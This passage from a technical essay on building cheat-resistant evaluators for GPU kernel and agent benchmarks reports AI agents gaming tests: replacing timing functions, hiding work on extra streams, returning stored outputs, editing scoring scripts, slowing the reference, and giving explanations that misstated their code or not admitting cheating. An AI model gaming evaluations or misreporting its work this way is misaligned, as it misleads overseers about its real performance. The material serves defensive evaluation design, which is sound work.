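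The method ignores how long memory access takes, so a program that constantly waits for data from main memory gets the same virtual time as one that finds everything in the cache. It also ignores time spent asleep or waiting for the operating system, so the organisers still need a limit in real seconds. Two other large Polish contests declined to adopt it because they thought their contestants and problem-setters had enough experience with real time.

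Instruction counting suits untrusted candidates that run on ordinary processors and only have to finish within a generous limit. It would be a poor way to score GPU kernels, because much of the skill in writing a fast kernel lies in moving less data, and an instruction count reflects little of the time this saves.

### Honest programs that lose speed

Some defences prevent honest candidates from running as fast as they could. For example, *SOL-ExecBench* bans extra streams and acknowledges that candidates may therefore not be able to fully reproduce a baseline made with PyTorch's own compiler.

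The benchmark also relies on PyTorch's standard memory allocator, which may keep holding memory after it has been released. This can disadvantage a candidate that allocates memory another way on tasks that use more than half of the GPU's memory (over 96 gigabytes on a B200), because the candidate may need the memory PyTorch is holding. The developers could turn this behaviour off, build a modified version of PyTorch, or write the reference without PyTorch, but they say each option would make the benchmark less compatible, harder to read or harder to maintain.

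An evaluator's developer can measure such losses by running trusted fast kernels with each defence on and off. If a defence slows all of them equally, their ranking stays the same. If it slows only one style of programming, it distorts the results, and a model in training may also learn to avoid that style.

### Honest programs that fail

A defence can also reject an honest program. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes this happening when AI agents repaired an evaluator. One agent looks for a way to cheat, a second changes the evaluator to block it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The change is kept only if the third agent succeeds. For KernelBench, the researchers saved money by using the benchmark's reference solution in place of the third agent.

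The final evaluator stopped every attack in the researchers' test set, but it also rejected every honest kernel. The original evaluator had accepted 98% of the honest kernels from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% of those from Claude Opus 4.7. The repairs had blocked `load_inline`, the PyTorch function that the task instructions use to compile custom GPU code. Nobody noticed because the reference is ordinary PyTorch code and never compiles a custom kernel.

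A second fault came from isolating the timed runs too finely. The repaired evaluator ran each timed call in a new thread, which broke kernels that opened their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library in one call and reused it in the next. Claude's kernels usually did this, while Gemini's usually used PyTorch's connection. When the agents had fixed the first fault but not the second, the evaluator accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels and only 22% of Claude's. A leaderboard based on that version would have shown a large gap between the models, almost all of it caused by the evaluator. Two rounds later, the first fault returned because the agents had copied in repairs from other tasks, and those repairs still contained it.

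The researchers then showed an agent one honest kernel that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The agent relaxed both checks, and acceptance rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude without readmitting any of the attacks.

Including a real solver in the loop helps but doesn't fix the problem. With one in the loop for Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The repaired test compared the model's gradients (the slopes that guide training) with those of a reference. This caught agents that faked success, but it also rejected solutions that added regularization, a common way to keep a model's parameters small.

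The remedy is to keep a varied collection of honest solutions and run all of them after every change to the evaluator. If a tenth of honest programmers use some technique, a random collection of $n$ solutions will miss it with probability $0.9^n$, so 29 solutions are needed for a 95% chance of including it. The solutions should come from several models or people, since those from one source tend to look alike.

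### Repeating a result

Secret seeds make it harder to repeat an evaluation. The evaluator in *GPU Forecasters* sets every random seed to 42, so anyone can generate the same inputs at any time. With a secret seed, outsiders have to wait until the evaluator publishes it. Publishing the seed takes far less space than publishing the inputs, which total almost 11 gigabytes per submission for the 80 correctness tests in the budget above.

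The seed alone isn't enough to reproduce a result, because a different version of PyTorch may turn it into different numbers and another GPU may round the reference's answer differently. The evaluator should therefore also log the versions of its own code, the libraries and the driver, along with the GPU model and its clock setting. It should also record how close the candidate came to failing, because a kernel whose largest error is 99% of the tolerance may fail on another machine, while one at 20% will probably pass on any.

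Running times vary even on the same machine. The evaluator in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* had exclusive use of a GPU, but when it compiled and ran the same code repeatedly, the times didn't always stay within the 3% variation expected from KernelBench. It therefore uses the median instead of the mean. If someone disputes a speed score, the fairest response is to time the frozen code again on new inputs and publish all the measurements from both sessions.

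### Keeping the evaluator working

Isolation adds to the work of maintaining the evaluator. The system that *KREX* uses to share GPUs contains about 20,000 lines of C++ for intercepting and dispatching GPU calls, 4,800 lines of Python, and 41,000 lines generated automatically from descriptions of the driver's functions. A candidate that uses an unsupported function fails, so somebody has to keep the system up to date with NVIDIA's changes. This is also a lot of code to trust. Anderson's rule that a security mechanism should be small enough to analyse completely favours a simpler evaluator, even if it leaves GPUs idle.

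Defences need upkeep too, because new exploits keep appearing. The main KernelBench experiments in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* used eight H200 GPUs for about 48 hours, and the researchers estimate they spent $5,000 on model calls for the whole study. That is affordable for a large benchmark but not for every small one. KernelBench was also a favourable case, because its tasks share one evaluator and a repair for one task helped the others.

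The evaluator also needs a policy for ordinary hardware faults. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an evaluator for four kernel tasks, one of them with 128 workloads. For the larger tasks, it starts a separate worker for each workload, up to a limit, and retries when the infrastructure fails temporarily. This stops a temporary fault from ruining an honest submission. But an untrusted candidate might be able to imitate such a fault when it receives an input it can't handle, and so get a different input. The evaluator should allow only a few retries, run each one on the same input in a new process, and log it. If a candidate needs far more retries than others on the same machine, someone should look at its code.

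## Can the evaluator check an answer without recomputing it?

When the reference is slow, the time spent running it dominates the cost formula. The evaluator can avoid most of that computation for some tasks, because checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. For example, a claimed factorisation can be checked by multiplying the factors, but finding them may take years.

### Program checkers

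Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, built a theory around this idea. A *program checker* examines one answer that a program gave to one input. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's original definition, in which the user chooses a confidence level $k$:

- If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
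- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

If the answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may do either.

Testing on samples requires inputs with known answers and uses them to guess how the program will behave on other inputs. A checker needs no known answers, but each result applies only to the answer checked. Someone who uses the program every day can therefore check each answer as it arrives. An evaluator gains less. The checker saves it from running the reference, but it still has to draw varied inputs to find out where a candidate fails.

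Running a trusted program and comparing the answers also satisfies the definition. Kompella and Adleman call this the trivial checker, and require a useful checker to be much faster than any program that solves the task.

Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, $a^b \bmod m$, on which RSA encryption depends. It uses the identity $a^b \cdot a^f = a^{b+f}$. The checker picks a random $f$, runs the program to get $a^f$ and $a^{b+f}$, and tests whether the program's three answers satisfy the identity. If the program is right for at least five sixths of all exponents, both extra answers are right at least about two thirds of the time. When they are both right, a wrong value of $a^b$ violates the identity, at least when $m$ is prime. The full checker first tests whether the program is right that often.

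This is risky with an untrusted candidate, because the definition assumes the program's answer depends only on its input. A candidate that keeps state between calls could give a wrong $a^b$ and adjust its later answers to match. The evaluator would have to run each call in a new process, or use a checker that needs only the original output.

### Freivalds' algorithm

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a checker of that kind for matrix multiplication in 1977. A candidate has received two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and returned a matrix $C$, which should equal $AB$. The evaluator does the following:

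1. It draws a random vector $r$ with $n$ entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It computes $Br$ and multiplies the result by $A$, which gives $A(Br)$.
3. It computes $Cr$.
4. It accepts if the two vectors are equal.

The evaluator never multiplies two matrices, only a matrix and a vector, which is far cheaper.

Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give a small example of a wrong product, in which a memory fault has swapped the two columns:

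$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -6 \\ 1 & 6 \end{bmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 6 \end{bmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{bmatrix} 6 & 5 \\ 6 & 7 \end{bmatrix}$$

There are four possible choices of $r$:

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | Reject |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | Reject |
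| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | Accept |

The wrong matrix passes the check half the time. An older method that compares row and column sums would always accept it, because the swap changes none of these sums.

A wrong product never survives more than half the time, and the proof is short. The version in the University of Washington's *lecture 13* starts from the error matrix $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. The evaluator accepts only if $Dr$ is zero everywhere, including in its $i$-th entry:

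$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij} r_j + \sum_{l \ne j} d_{il} r_l$$

Suppose the evaluator draws $r_j$ last. The sum on the right is then fixed, and at most one value of $r_j$ can cancel it. Since $r_j$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the entry is zero with probability at most 1/2.

A wrong product passes $k$ independent rounds of the check with probability at most $2^{-k}$. Each round takes three matrix–vector products of about $2n^2$ operations each, or about 101 million operations in total for $n = 4{,}096$. Twenty rounds take about 2 billion operations and reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to below one in a million. Recomputing the product takes 137 billion operations, about 68 times as many. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, and for $n = 32{,}768$ recomputing takes about 546 times as many operations as 20 rounds of the check.

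The check saves little for one short GPU kernel, because start-up takes most of the time. It is more useful for very large matrices, for a high-precision reference, or for an evaluator that checks thousands of timed outputs.

### Keeping the random vector secret

The proof assumes that $C$ doesn't depend on $r$. A candidate that knew $r$ could choose its errors so that they cancel in $Dr$.

Alpay and Başaran (2026) tested this danger in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. They use Freivalds' algorithm to attach evidence to published hardware benchmarks, so readers can check a result offline. When they fixed the random seed in advance to make the check repeatable, an adversary who knew the seed could get a matrix product accepted with an error half as large as the product itself. Repeating the check on four devices didn't help, because a coordinated attack fooled all four.

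Their remedy is to derive $r$ from a cryptographic hash of the claimed output, so that any change to the output also changes $r$. This requires more rounds, because an adversary can also compute the hash and keep altering the output until one version passes. With 20 rounds, that might take only about a million attempts. An evaluator that can keep secrets can more simply draw $r$ after copying the candidate's output.

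Drawing $r$ earlier can save time. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest that checkers in real-time systems should prepare and store their random bits in advance. An evaluator could compute $A(Br)$ before the candidate starts, leaving only $Cr$ to compute afterwards, but it would have to prevent the candidate from accessing $r$ during the run.

### What rounding does to the test

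The test for equality works for whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ round differently, so even a correct product will usually fail the test. The evaluator has to allow a tolerance, and the test then misses errors below it.

Ji and colleagues analyse this for a version in which the entries of $r$ are normally distributed random numbers. In exact arithmetic, one round would then catch a wrong product with probability 1. If the evaluator ignores differences up to $\varepsilon$, a wrong product survives a round with probability

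$$p \le 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma$ one can take the size of the error in the worst row of $D$, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Error size $\sigma$ | Highest chance of surviving one round | Rounds needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 $\varepsilon$ | Practically 100% | No practical number |
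| $\varepsilon$ | 68% | 37 |
| 10 $\varepsilon$ | 8% | 6 |
| 100 $\varepsilon$ | 0.8% | 3 |

Large errors are easier to catch than in Freivalds' original version, but errors near the tolerance can go undetected more than half the time. Alpay and Başaran also use normally distributed vectors, and they state a detection probability of $1 - 2^{-k}$ for deviations above their tolerance. That seems too high for deviations only slightly above the tolerance.

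The test is also worse than an entry-by-entry comparison at finding an isolated error, because each number it compares combines a whole row. If a row has 4,096 entries with independent rounding errors, their combined effect is about 64 times a single entry's rounding error and can mask one wrong entry.

Alpay and Başaran set the tolerance by measuring the discrepancy between the two vectors for correct products of the same size and precision, then tripling the largest value. In one demonstration, the tolerance was 0.000606 and a correct FP16 product had a discrepancy of 0.000306. Flipping one bit of the output raised the discrepancy to 0.00201, and a product computed in FP8, an 8-bit format, had a discrepancy of 0.00158, so the check rejected both. The check would miss some flipped bits, because flipping the lowest bits of a number has less effect than ordinary rounding.

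Freivalds' algorithm depends on matrix multiplication being linear, and many kernels do more than multiply matrices. For attention, which has a softmax between two matrix products, Alpay and Başaran's verifier recomputes the intermediate results in 32 bits, so it saves little time. They do have a fast check for kernels that add numbers into buckets, which gives each bucket a random weight and compares the weighted total of the buckets with the weighted total of the input numbers. For an operation like ReLU, recomputing the answer takes about as long as reading it, so no checker could save much time. Most kernel evaluators will therefore still need a reference for many tasks.

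### Answers that come with a certificate

A candidate can make checking easier by returning evidence along with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that do this. Such a program takes an input $x$ and returns an answer $y$ with a *certificate* $w$. A simple checker then decides whether $w$ proves that $y$ is right for $x$.

Suppose the task is to fill as many jobs as possible, with at most one job per worker and one worker per job. A candidate returns 40 assignments as the maximum. As a certificate, it also returns a list of 40 items, each a worker or a job, such that every permitted pairing includes at least one item on the list. Each assignment therefore includes a listed item, and no two assignments can share one, so there can't be more than 40. The checker only has to go through the permitted pairings once. Such a list always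 exists for this task, but the check doesn't depend on that.

Unlike a checksum, a certificate is safe to accept from an untrusted candidate, because no valid certificate exists for a wrong answer. If the certificate passes, the answer is right even if somebody has tampered with the program. The evaluator only has to trust the checker, which can be small. In LEDA, a library of algorithms, the program for a more general version of the assignment problem has 280 lines and its checker has 26. The evaluator should still limit the certificate's size and the time it spends checking.

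*IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses certificates to control an AI system that rewrites a verification program. The program decides whether a hardware design can ever reach a forbidden state. If it finds that the design can, it must return as its certificate the sequence of steps that leads there, which a simulator replays. If it finds that the design is safe, it must return an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that no step can break and that no forbidden state satisfies. A separate program checks these three properties. One missing or invalid certificate is enough to reject a change to the code, however fast the change makes the program.

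In one case, a change would have solved nine more of the 100 problems used for scoring, but its certificates failed. If Miao and colleagues had looked only at performance, they would have adopted the change and built later versions on unsound code.

After 200 rounds, the program solved 94 of 100 problems that the search had not used, up from 75. A better underlying logic solver alone raised the number to 85, and the AI system's changes seem to account for the other nine.

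### Proofs from untrusted authors

Mathematical proofs are certificates too, if they are written in a language that a computer can check. Lean's *Comparator* judges such proofs when the author has a reason to cheat. The evaluator supplies a trusted file that states the theorem, and the author supplies a file that should contain the same theorem with a proof. If Comparator accepts, it guarantees three things:

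- The proof is of the theorem the evaluator stated.
- It uses no axioms beyond those the evaluator permits.
- Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepts it.

The author could otherwise redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add an axiom that assumes the result.

Building the author's file can run code, so Comparator builds it in a sandbox. The build can read the whole file system but can write only to device files and the project's build directory. Read access is harmless here because there is no hidden answer to find. Comparator then exports the proof, compares all the definitions used in the theorem's statement, checks the axioms and replays the proof in the kernel. It doesn't load the compiled files directly, because a sophisticated attacker might exploit that. The guarantee also depends on the sandbox and the kernel being sound. The evaluator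 can add a second, independent kernel so that an error in one kernel is not enough to break the guarantee.

Comparator can't tell whether the theorem expresses what the evaluator meant, so a badly posed theorem creates the same adequacy problem as a weak test. Some challenges leave a definition for the author to fill in, for instance to say whether a conjecture is true or false. The author could fill it in with the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, although it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Lean's documentation therefore requires an additional check of all such answers, possibly by a person.

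### Planted answers

Checking can also take little work when a task consists of many small computations. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) considers a project that pays participants to search a large set of inputs. The organiser secretly picks a few inputs from a participant's share, computes their results, and asks the participant to report which inputs produce them. If the function is hard to reverse, the participant can find the planted inputs only by working through the share.

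A volunteer who does a fraction $q$ of the work finds all $m$ planted inputs with probability $q^m$. With ten planted inputs, a volunteer who does half the work finds them all about 0.1% of the time, but one who does 90% of the work finds them all 35% of the time. The organiser also has to hide the number of planted inputs, because a volunteer who knew it could stop after finding the last one. One way to hide it is to add results that no input in the volunteer's share produces.

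Planted answers detect skipped work well but rare errors poorly. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, make the same objection to checking a small sample of answers, because such checks work only if wrong answers are fairly common.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

Walfish and Blumberg's 2015 survey covers a more general method, in which whoever ran a program (the prover) also proves to a verifier that it produced a given output. The prover and the verifier translate the program into a circuit of simple logical operations. The prover records the value on every wire and encodes this record redundantly, so that any false step causes inconsistencies in many places. The verifier checks a few random places and rejects the proof if they are inconsistent. As with Freivalds' algorithm, a prover that knew the verifier's choices in advance could fool it.

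The prover does most of the extra computation. In the best systems of that time, producing the proof took 10 to 100 times as long as running the computation, and these systems handled only computations made up of similar parallel blocks. More general systems were slower. In most of them, the verifier also had to do a lot of preparatory computation for each program, which saved time overall only if the program was run on many inputs.

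This arrangement suits a phone that relies on a rented remote server. An evaluator that owns a GPU can usually run the reference with less computation than the proof would require. The proof also shows that the output exactly matches that of one particular program, whereas a kernel may round differently and still be within the tolerance.

### Right answers that took no time

None of these methods measures how long an answer took to produce. The eigenvalue submission that returned stored answers would have passed any checker, because all its answers were correct. A verification program could likewise store valid certificates, such as invariants for 100 known problems. Miao and colleagues' unseen problems guard against this, and so would inputs from a new secret seed. When speed counts, the evaluator must therefore still control the inputs and the clock. A Lean proof isn't timed, so its author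 may prepare it in advance.

If the evaluator stops the clock when it receives the answer, a candidate can guess "safe" immediately and search for the invariant that serves as its certificate afterwards. The clock should run until the certificate arrives, at least when the answer is easy to guess.

Faster checks make it more practical to check every timed output. For the 2,400 timed runs in the earlier budget, 20 rounds of Freivalds' algorithm on 4,096-wide matrices would take about 4.8 trillion operations instead of 330 trillion. Moving the outputs to a separate process would take as long as before, so copying could well take longer than checking.

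## What does the design stop in practice, and what gets past it?

When NVIDIA's researchers had AI agents optimise the kernels in *SOL-ExecBench*, the benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%). Sorting these by the condition they broke shows how much cheating an evaluator can rule out by controlling the inputs, the answers and the clock.

| What the submission did | Rejected | Condition it broke | What prevents it |
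|---|---|---|---|
| Computed at lower precision than the task calls for | 259 | Adequacy | A tighter tolerance |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | Isolation | A clock the candidate can't reach |
| Hid work on other streams | 100 | Completion | Copying the output before the clock stops |
| Returned stored outputs | 67 | Freshness | New inputs for every timed run |
| Other, such as hiding work on extra threads or computing only until the first check | 29 | Completion or binding | Copying and checking every timed output |

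An evaluator that met every condition except adequacy would have defeated 330 of these submissions (56%), but not the 259 in the first row. A kernel that rounds its numbers to 16 bits still computes its answers from the evaluator's inputs while the clock is running, so only the tolerance determines whether it passes. *SOL-ExecBench* responded by tightening its tolerances.

The counts include only what was detected by the runtime checks or by a language model reading the code. NVIDIA doesn't report how many hacks these methods missed or how many of the 589 were false alarms. The submissions also weren't independent. After each round, the system showed the accepted solutions to the next group of agents, so a trick that escaped detection could spread.

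Adequacy has to be fixed task by task. Before release, *SOL-ExecBench* also ran an optimising agent on every proposed task and dropped those where the agent gained speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the description.

### Protecting the score and protecting the answers

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compared open and protected evaluators. Its agents had to improve a machine-learning program in a folder that also held the test data and the script that computes the score. The programs predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of sentences. One protection computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the folder. The other stopped the training program from reading the test data.

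| Protection | Scripted attack on the score | Scripted attack on the test data | Ordinary runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring script | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage was the same for both language models, TinyLlama and Qwen. The scripted attacks ran 120 times per model under each arrangement, but the repetitions add little because a fixed script either works or doesn't. The results show that neither protection can replace the other, because one prevents modification and the other prevents unauthorized reading.

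In the ordinary runs, where the agents were only supposed to improve the score, they changed the scoring script half the time and never read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen used two agent designs in equal numbers, so a rate of exactly 50% for both models suggests that one design nearly always edited the script and the other almost never did. Atinafu and Cohen also count any edit to the script as an attempt, though a weak model may edit it by mistake. The 50% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat, but the protection works whether or not the edit is deliberate.

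The clean script increased the median running time of the ordinary runs by 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added about 2%, and the detectors raised no false alarms. The experiment excluded attacks on the operating system. The software that logged and blocked file access also ran in the same process as the agent's code, where a more capable agent might have bypassed it.

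### Stronger attackers

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* used Gemini 3 Flash as both the attacking and the repairing agent, then tested the repaired evaluators against stronger models. For KernelBench, the researchers collected 15 attack strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out each one about nine times. They also had models attack without hints.

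| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

The repairing agents arrived at much of the design described here by fixing one attack after another. The final KernelBench evaluator runs the reference and the candidate in separate processes, draws unpredictable seeds, synchronizes all streams and rejects objects that postpone their computation.

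The 0% is less reassuring than it looks. An attack counted as a success only if it reported a speedup of at least 12×, so a trick that made a real 1.2× speedup look like 3× didn't count. The researchers chose that threshold partly to exclude a few kernels that had gained 10–12× by switching to TF32, so the test mostly excludes reduced precision, the most common offence on *SOL-ExecBench*. They also generated the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the evaluator, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the fixes. They ran these tests only on matrix multiplication, where random inputs leave few shortcuts. The loop's attacking agent was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped it after 14 rounds.

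Being able to read the evaluator's code helped that agent a great deal. In one task it raised its reported speedup to 93,862× by slowing down the reference. In-loop attackers with the code succeeded this way twice, but none of 49 attempts without the code did. In another loop, the attacker couldn't read the code and the tasks didn't share repairs. The attacker found no more attacks after two rounds, and the loop classed the evaluator as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then broke this evaluator in 61% of its attempts without hints, the same rate as for the original evaluator. This result fits Anderson's warning that a failed attack leaves security unknown.

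To stop many of the attacks, the evaluator at first relied on rules that also blocked honest kernels. After five rounds, the repaired evaluator stopped 95% of Gemini's hinted attacks and all of its unhinted ones. But when the researchers relaxed those rules, 41% of the hinted attacks and 61% of the unhinted ones worked again. By the eighth round, relaxing the same rules let no attacks through.

The repairs helped less on Terminal Bench because its evaluator controls less. The agent works at a command line inside a container instead of returning an array, and the tests then inspect what it left there. The known strategies alter the programs and settings that these tests rely on.

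Some Terminal Bench tasks can't be tested reliably from inside the container. One asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so any test must pass both or fail both. The researchers conclude that such tasks need a different test environment.

### How common are these weaknesses?

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, an AI system they built that reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and writes a program to exploit them. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and on nine it got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task.

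BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but a few caused most of the damage. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the evaluator shared an environment with the agent, trusted output that the agent could alter, or both. Two others left the answers where the agent could access them, and the last two let the agent's input run as code in the evaluator.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, is one of the benchmarks that accept test results the agent can alter. Its evaluator applies the agent's patch in a container and runs the tests in the same container. The evaluator restores the original test files before running them, but a patch can still change the reported results without fixing the bug because it isn't isolated from the tests.

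These results show what an attacker with the code could do, but they provide little evidence of how often agents do it. They also come from benchmarks for general agents, and kernel evaluators have different weaknesses, especially in timing.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the repaired versions. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had better isolation and stricter handling of the tested agent's output. Three rounds of repairs brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two. On the other benchmarks, the coding agent could patch individual flaws but couldn't move the boundary between evaluator and candidate. An evaluator's author should therefore settle that boundary before writing any other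 defence.

### Times that are too short to be true

Even a well-isolated evaluator can have an unnoticed flaw. A plausibility bound depends only on the task and the hardware, so it can reveal such a flaw even when nobody knows how the cheating works.

Suppose a task needs $W$ arithmetic operations and has to move $Q$ bytes between the GPU's memory and its computing units. If the GPU can do at most $P$ operations and move at most $B$ bytes a second, the arithmetic takes at least $W/P$ and the data transfer at least $Q/B$. The GPU can do both at once, so adding the two times would give too high a bound. But the kernel can't finish before the slower of the two:

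$$L = \max\left(\frac{W}{P},\; \frac{Q}{B}\right)$$

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab uses the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, as calculated earlier. Reading both matrices once and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes only about 0.03 milliseconds at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, so the arithmetic sets the minimum runtime.

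For smaller matrices, memory becomes the limit. Multiplying two $N \times N$ matrices takes $2N^3$ operations and, at two bytes per number, moves $6N^2$ bytes. Computing and moving the data take equal time when $N = 3P/B$, which is about 890 on this GPU. Memory also limits ReLU at any large size, because ReLU does only one simple operation per number. On a 4,096 × 4,096 array in BF16, the bound is 0.02 milliseconds. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, with a 374× speedup, would almost certainly have failed such a test.

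The bound is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them can make it too high:

- *Precision.* At full 32-bit precision, an H100 does at most about 67 trillion operations a second, so the bound for the same product is 2.05 milliseconds. This will expose many kernels that secretly use 16 bits. If the rules allow 16 bits, however, the evaluator has to use the lower bound.
- *The algorithm.* Strassen's method for multiplying matrices saves an eighth of the multiplications each time a program applies it.
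- *The data.* *SOL-ExecBench* calculates its bounds from the shapes of the arrays and ignores their values. An honest kernel can beat such a bound if the numbers repeat or contain many zeros.
- *The cache.* If some of the data is already in the GPU's cache, the kernel doesn't have to fetch it from memory.

HPCAgent-Bench leaves a margin for such errors by assuming twice the peak memory speed.

The bound also misses a lot of cheating. If the best legitimate kernel takes 0.4 milliseconds and the bound is 0.138 milliseconds, a false time of 0.2 milliseconds goes undetected because it is above the bound. The submission that merged 15 calls into one did all the required work, so no correct bound on the total time could have caught it.

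A cap on speedups is simpler but less informative. On *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with its distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than ten times as long as that limit. A large speedup can be legitimate when the reference is slow.

Evaluators treat violations differently. Gao and colleagues keep the score and flag the case for review. The *SOL-ExecBench* paper also describes a violation as a reason to inspect both the bound and the kernel. However, *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists a system by Cursor and NVIDIA that relies on the benchmark invalidating such results. Review is fairer on a leaderboard, where a wrong bound could otherwise disqualify an excellent kernel. Invalidating the result is safer in training, where there are too many kernels for people to inspect and a single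 false record can do a lot of damage.

Other quick tests also help. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel, written by the company's own agent, that combined a matrix multiplication, random dropout and a softmax. Its reported speedup on KernelBench was 104×, but it was reading garbage from memory. The kernel passed every check until Wafer added one for determinism, which tests whether the same input always produces the same output.

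### Reading the code

People and language models can also read a candidate's source code to look for cheating. Experts wrote the first rules for KernelGuard, the filter for GPU MODE's competitions, and a language model with tools looks for anything the rules miss. When the model flags a new trick with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a fixed rule, which costs less to run and is easier to audit.

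Baslak and colleagues report results from three competitions for AMD hardware over 32 days. Before they added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards.

This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Entrants may have left or run out of ideas, and a few automated agents could account for thousands of submissions. At the old rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacks, roughly 1,260 more than were counted. Some of those may never have been submitted because entrants gave up on cheating, which is what the filter is meant to achieve. Others may have got past the filter, and the counts can't distinguish between the two.

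The rule-based part of KernelGuard is publicly available from PyPI's *KernelGuard* page, so entrants can test a submission against it before entering, though the competition may use different settings. Gao and colleagues publish the principles behind CANN Bench's checks but keep the exact triggers private. This secrecy makes the checks harder to evade but goes against the principle of open design.

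False alarms make up a larger share of flags as cheating gets rarer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest submissions. If 3.45% of submissions are hacks, about 62% of the flagged ones are real. If only 0.37% are hacks, the figure drops to 14%. A flag should therefore lead to a second test whenever possible, such as inputs designed to break the suspected shortcut.

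*EvilGenie* found that language models were highly effective reviewers in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little. In the audit behind *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, a language model classified 75% of 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a flagged hack and found no false alarms. That accuracy is partly due to the setting, because the agents had been told to look for shortcuts and most passing attempts really were hacks.

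Kernels are harder to judge because taking advantage of a task's details is part of the skill. Even among the kernels that both reviewing models in KernelBench-Verified flagged, a third were legitimate. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a programmer describes spending a few hours with Claude on METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge, where Claude also reviews the submitted kernel for cheating. The programmer concluded that the reviewer produces false positives, but this is one person's account of their own entry, so it doesn't establish how often that happens.

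A model's explanation of its code can also mislead human reviewers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, the numbers in the code differed from those the model said it was using. Reviewers should either check the explanation against the code or ignore the explanation.

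Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark plants a known loophole in each task so that a program can detect whether the agent used it. This reliably measures how often models exploit the planted loopholes, but it can't reveal any others.

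### Do newer models still cheat?

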